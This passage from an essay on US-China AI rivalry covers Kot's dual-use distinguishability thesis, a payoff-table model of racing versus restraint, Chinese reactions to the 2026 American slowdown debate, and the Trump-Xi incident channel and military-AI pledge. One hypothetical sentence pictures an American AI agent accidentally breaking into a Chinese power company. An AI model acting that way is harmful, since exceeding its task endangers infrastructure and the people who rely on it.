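Kot's thesis helps explain why the American controls became so broad. Since the 1990s the United States has tried to sell dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, to civilian buyers in China while blocking exports that would significantly strengthen the PLA. This works only if American officials can tell civilian use from military use. Kot calls the ease of doing so "dual-use distinguishability" and argues that it depends on a country's political economy as well as on the technology.

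Two features of the Chinese economy make it difficult for Washington to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Private companies are subordinate to the state, which can press them to hand over technology for military use. Civilian and military industries are also closely connected, so an advance in one is likely to reach the other. Kot argues that Xi's efforts to enlist more of Chinese society in national security made the distinction even harder to draw, and that Washington therefore moved from restricting particular buyers to restricting the whole country. Washington may be unable to tell a hospital supplier from a front company for a weapons laboratory, and a countrywide rule denies access to both.

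The 2017 plan gave American officials reason for suspicion because it encourages civilian researchers to join major defence projects. An official who read it would have doubted that a chip sold to a Chinese university would stay in civilian hands.

Kot warns that a single case is a narrow basis for a theory, and that the thesis may overstate the contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. Fear of China could also cause some of the ambiguity that is supposed to explain that fear, because an official who already fears China will see military links in more Chinese companies.

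Chinese observers have a similar problem with the United States, because the Pentagon wanted help from businesses and universities for its Third Offset Strategy. With Mythos, the difficulty is in the technology itself, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. Separating companies from armies more clearly in either country would not change that.

### A numerical illustration

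Suppose two countries must each choose whether to hold back or race in AI. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each result is for the country making the choice.

| Choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race (first case) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (second case) | 5 | 2 |

In the first case, both countries do best if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone gets nothing. Let p be the chance, in one government's estimate, that the other will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

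A small loss of trust can be enough to start a race. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If each government sees a 70 per cent chance that the other will hold back, holding back has an expected value of 2.8 and racing 2.7. At 60 per cent, the values are 2.4 and 2.6, so both countries race and get 2 each instead of 4, even though neither country's goals have changed.

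In the second case, racing alone is worth 5, so the expected value of racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is always more than 4p, because p cannot be greater than 1. A government would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. Mistaken beliefs about the other side's intentions therefore matter a great deal in the first case, but correcting them in the second would not change either government's choice.

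Part of the policy dispute is about which case applies. Americans who think the first country to build AGI will dominate the world for good are describing the second case, probably with a number far above 5. People who compare AI to electricity are closer to the first case, as are many people who worry about safety. Zeng points out that a state in a hurry may cut short the testing of AI weapons and deploy them before it understands them, which endangers the winner as well as the loser. Racing alone is less attractive if the resulting weapons are unreliable.

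Governments can also misjudge each other's payoffs. If Washington thinks China's payoff from racing alone is 5, it will expect China to race and will race too, even if both countries are actually in the first case.

The example also shows how the ambiguity that Kot describes can lead Washington to race. Suppose Washington begins with an even chance that China will hold back, and China then publishes a plan for civilian AI. If a government intending to race would be just as likely to publish that plan as one intending to hold back, the chance stays at one half and Washington races. If a government intending to hold back were twice as likely to publish it as one intending to race, the chance would rise to two thirds, which is just enough for Washington to hold back.

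Better monitoring could help even in the second case, where two countries with no way to check on each other would have no reason to keep a promise of restraint. Suppose each country had an even chance of detecting that the other was racing early enough to join in, leaving both with 2. Racing alone would then be worth 3.5 on average, and holding back alone 1. Holding back would again make sense if p were at least two thirds.

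### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Zeng warns that strategic anxiety is pushing both countries to invest more in military AI, and that the race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy ending in conflict between two nuclear states. A self-fulfilling prophecy is possible in the first case of the example, where a false belief that the other side will race can cause both to race, but not in the second, where both would have raced anyway.

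American fear of a Chinese AGI project could help bring one about. The Wire China reported that there was no sign of the Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that Sam Altman had described in 2017, yet commissions and prominent think tanks later urged Washington to start one. An American project could well persuade Beijing that it needed one too, but through the end of 2026 the Chinese government had not given AGI that kind of priority.

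The idea that each country's fear of the other speeds up both has come closer to being true for chips. American officials restricted sales of advanced chips to keep them from China's military, and this gave Chinese companies and officials a much stronger reason to build a supply that Washington cannot control. China would have pursued that goal anyway, but probably more slowly.

### Commercial and domestic motives

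Fear may be a minor cause of the race. American AI companies would still compete with one another if China had no AI industry, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke think the real race for AGI is among those companies. Without fear of the United States, Chinese provinces would still want growth, and an ageing China would still need robots and better clinics. In Singer and Sheehan's theory, Chinese AI policy depends on the state of the economy as well as on how far behind the leadership feels.

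The objection that commercial rivalry, not fear, drives the two countries is strong for commercial AI but weak for defence and supply chains. Rivalry explains why OpenAI and Alibaba train large models, but not why the United States forbids Nvidia to sell its best chips to a large market, or why China subsidises domestic chips that are inferior to Nvidia's. In those cases both governments accept economic losses for the sake of security.

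Companies can also make the fear worse. A firm that wants a defence contract or lighter regulation has reason to exaggerate the foreign threat, as several American and Chinese companies have done. This makes commercial rivalry and fear hard to separate, because companies that would race anyway are also encouraging governments' fear.

Another objection is that the fears may be accurate. Some PLA authors do want weapons a generation ahead of those of developed countries, and Washington does want to slow Chinese AI. A security dilemma in the strict sense requires two countries that would both be content with safety. But China aimed for world leadership in its 2017 plan, and the Trump administration seeks "global dominance" in its AI Action Plan. If both governments mean what they say, better communication would not remove the conflict.

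A fear can be accurate partly because of what earlier fears led people to do. China has more reason to worry about losing American chips than it did in 2017, because the United States has since cut off access to many of them. Some fears were also exaggerated from the start. PLA authors overestimated American military AI, and Nicolas Chaillan thought China had won. Correcting such large mistakes would be useful even if the two countries' aims do conflict.

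### How China received the American slowdown debate

The 2026 debate about slowing AI shows how each country's expectations affect its willingness to hold back. Thompson often hears Americans argue that the United States should slow down before machines escape human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. The claim that China won't slow down is an estimate of p. In the first case, American policy depends on whether that estimate is right, while in the second, the United States would keep racing even if it were wrong.

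*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) examined whether China had rejected a slowdown. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require deliberately slowing development. Some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but they prompted no official response or major policy debate.

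In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown, but he also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to protect the American lead over China. Chinese state media attacked the essay within days, and Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Editorials there and in China Daily argued that Amodei wanted to hold China back and then use the American lead to write global rules without Chinese input. They also said that American companies and security officials smear China to justify export controls, huge spending and regulations that keep out smaller American competitors.

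Sheehan and Zhuang found that these attacks focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei and others talked about China, and only lightly on the merits of slowing down. The contrast with the summer supports the idea of a security dilemma, since Beijing objected when an American tied restraint to measures that would weaken China. But the comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay came twelve days before Xi's visit to the White House, when Chinese officials had more reason to answer an American of his prominence.

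Outside the state media, the most common reaction in China was scepticism. Many sceptics questioned the motives of the people calling for a slowdown, and others doubted that one was feasible. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier models and interested in slowing development as one response. These private conversations are useful evidence because the speakers had little to gain from contradicting the state media. But they are hard to generalise from, and Sheehan and Zhuang say that the wider community does not support a slowdown.

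Other Chinese experts thought the American debate made no difference to China. They told Global Times that Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who opposed any moratorium both aimed to contain China (Qi Xijia, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). A Chinese official who believed this would put the chance of American restraint close to zero. In the first case of the example, the official would then race, and Americans would take that as proof that China won't slow down.

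### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November. The May meeting seems to have produced at most a general understanding on AI. In July a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). The consensus presumably dated from May, but Lin did not describe it.

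The September meeting produced a regular government dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But in the published statements, shown side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The two texts are otherwise nearly identical.

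If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain before Beijing treated the break-in as an attack. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. Officials may also hesitate to report an accident that reveals what their country's secret models can do.

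Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Xi urged safeguards, but Trump, in a simple case of the security dilemma, said he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. That would go further than the incident channel, since each side would learn how the other looks for dangerous abilities. After the meeting, he instead emphasised that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

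In one sentence, Bessent said the pledge covered "any military decisions" made by AI and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would restrict an air-defence system that has seconds to shoot down a missile, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Checking compliance would also be difficult, because a foreign observer cannot easily tell whether an officer or a program chose a target.

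These agreements are weak evidence of which case of the example is real. Both countries give up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline and promising human involvement, so they would have reason to sign in either case. A limit on the size of new models, with inspections, would be much stronger evidence, because a government that expected to gain by racing alone would have a strong reason to refuse it. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* mentions the difficulty of verifying any agreement and critics' suspicion that Beijing uses such talks mainly to complain about export controls.

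Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement. The competition continued, so the agreement does not seem to have affected it either. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions that same week, and China had proposed export controls of its own in October. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Using American influence to spread safer practices

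Zeng proposes making use of China's attention to the United States. If Chinese strategists copy American ideas, they may also adopt American rules on military AI. Zeng wants Washington to set an example by keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, supporting international governance and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. In Zeng's view, the United States could do this if it had more confidence in its lead. Both governments would also have to stop treating AI as a zero-sum contest.

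Some American efforts to set rules for AI have given China a reason to reject them. Zeng criticises the AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon founded in 2020 to promote responsible military AI, because the defence secretary at the time said it would help allies to counter China and Russia. A Chinese officer is unlikely to adopt a rule that its sponsors promote as a way to counter China, and Amodei's slowdown proposal had much the same problem.

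The articles Zeng studied focus more on American weapons and research programmes than on American restraint. An officer who thinks the United States leads because it invested early has no reason to copy its safety rules, unless those rules also seem to make its weapons better. They could seem to, since commanders in any country want reliable weapons.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the 2026 pledge extends a similar principle to other military uses of AI. But at the White House in September 2026, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted them. Zeng's proposal assumes that Washington has safer practices that it wants others to copy, which was less clear in 2026 than when Zeng wrote.
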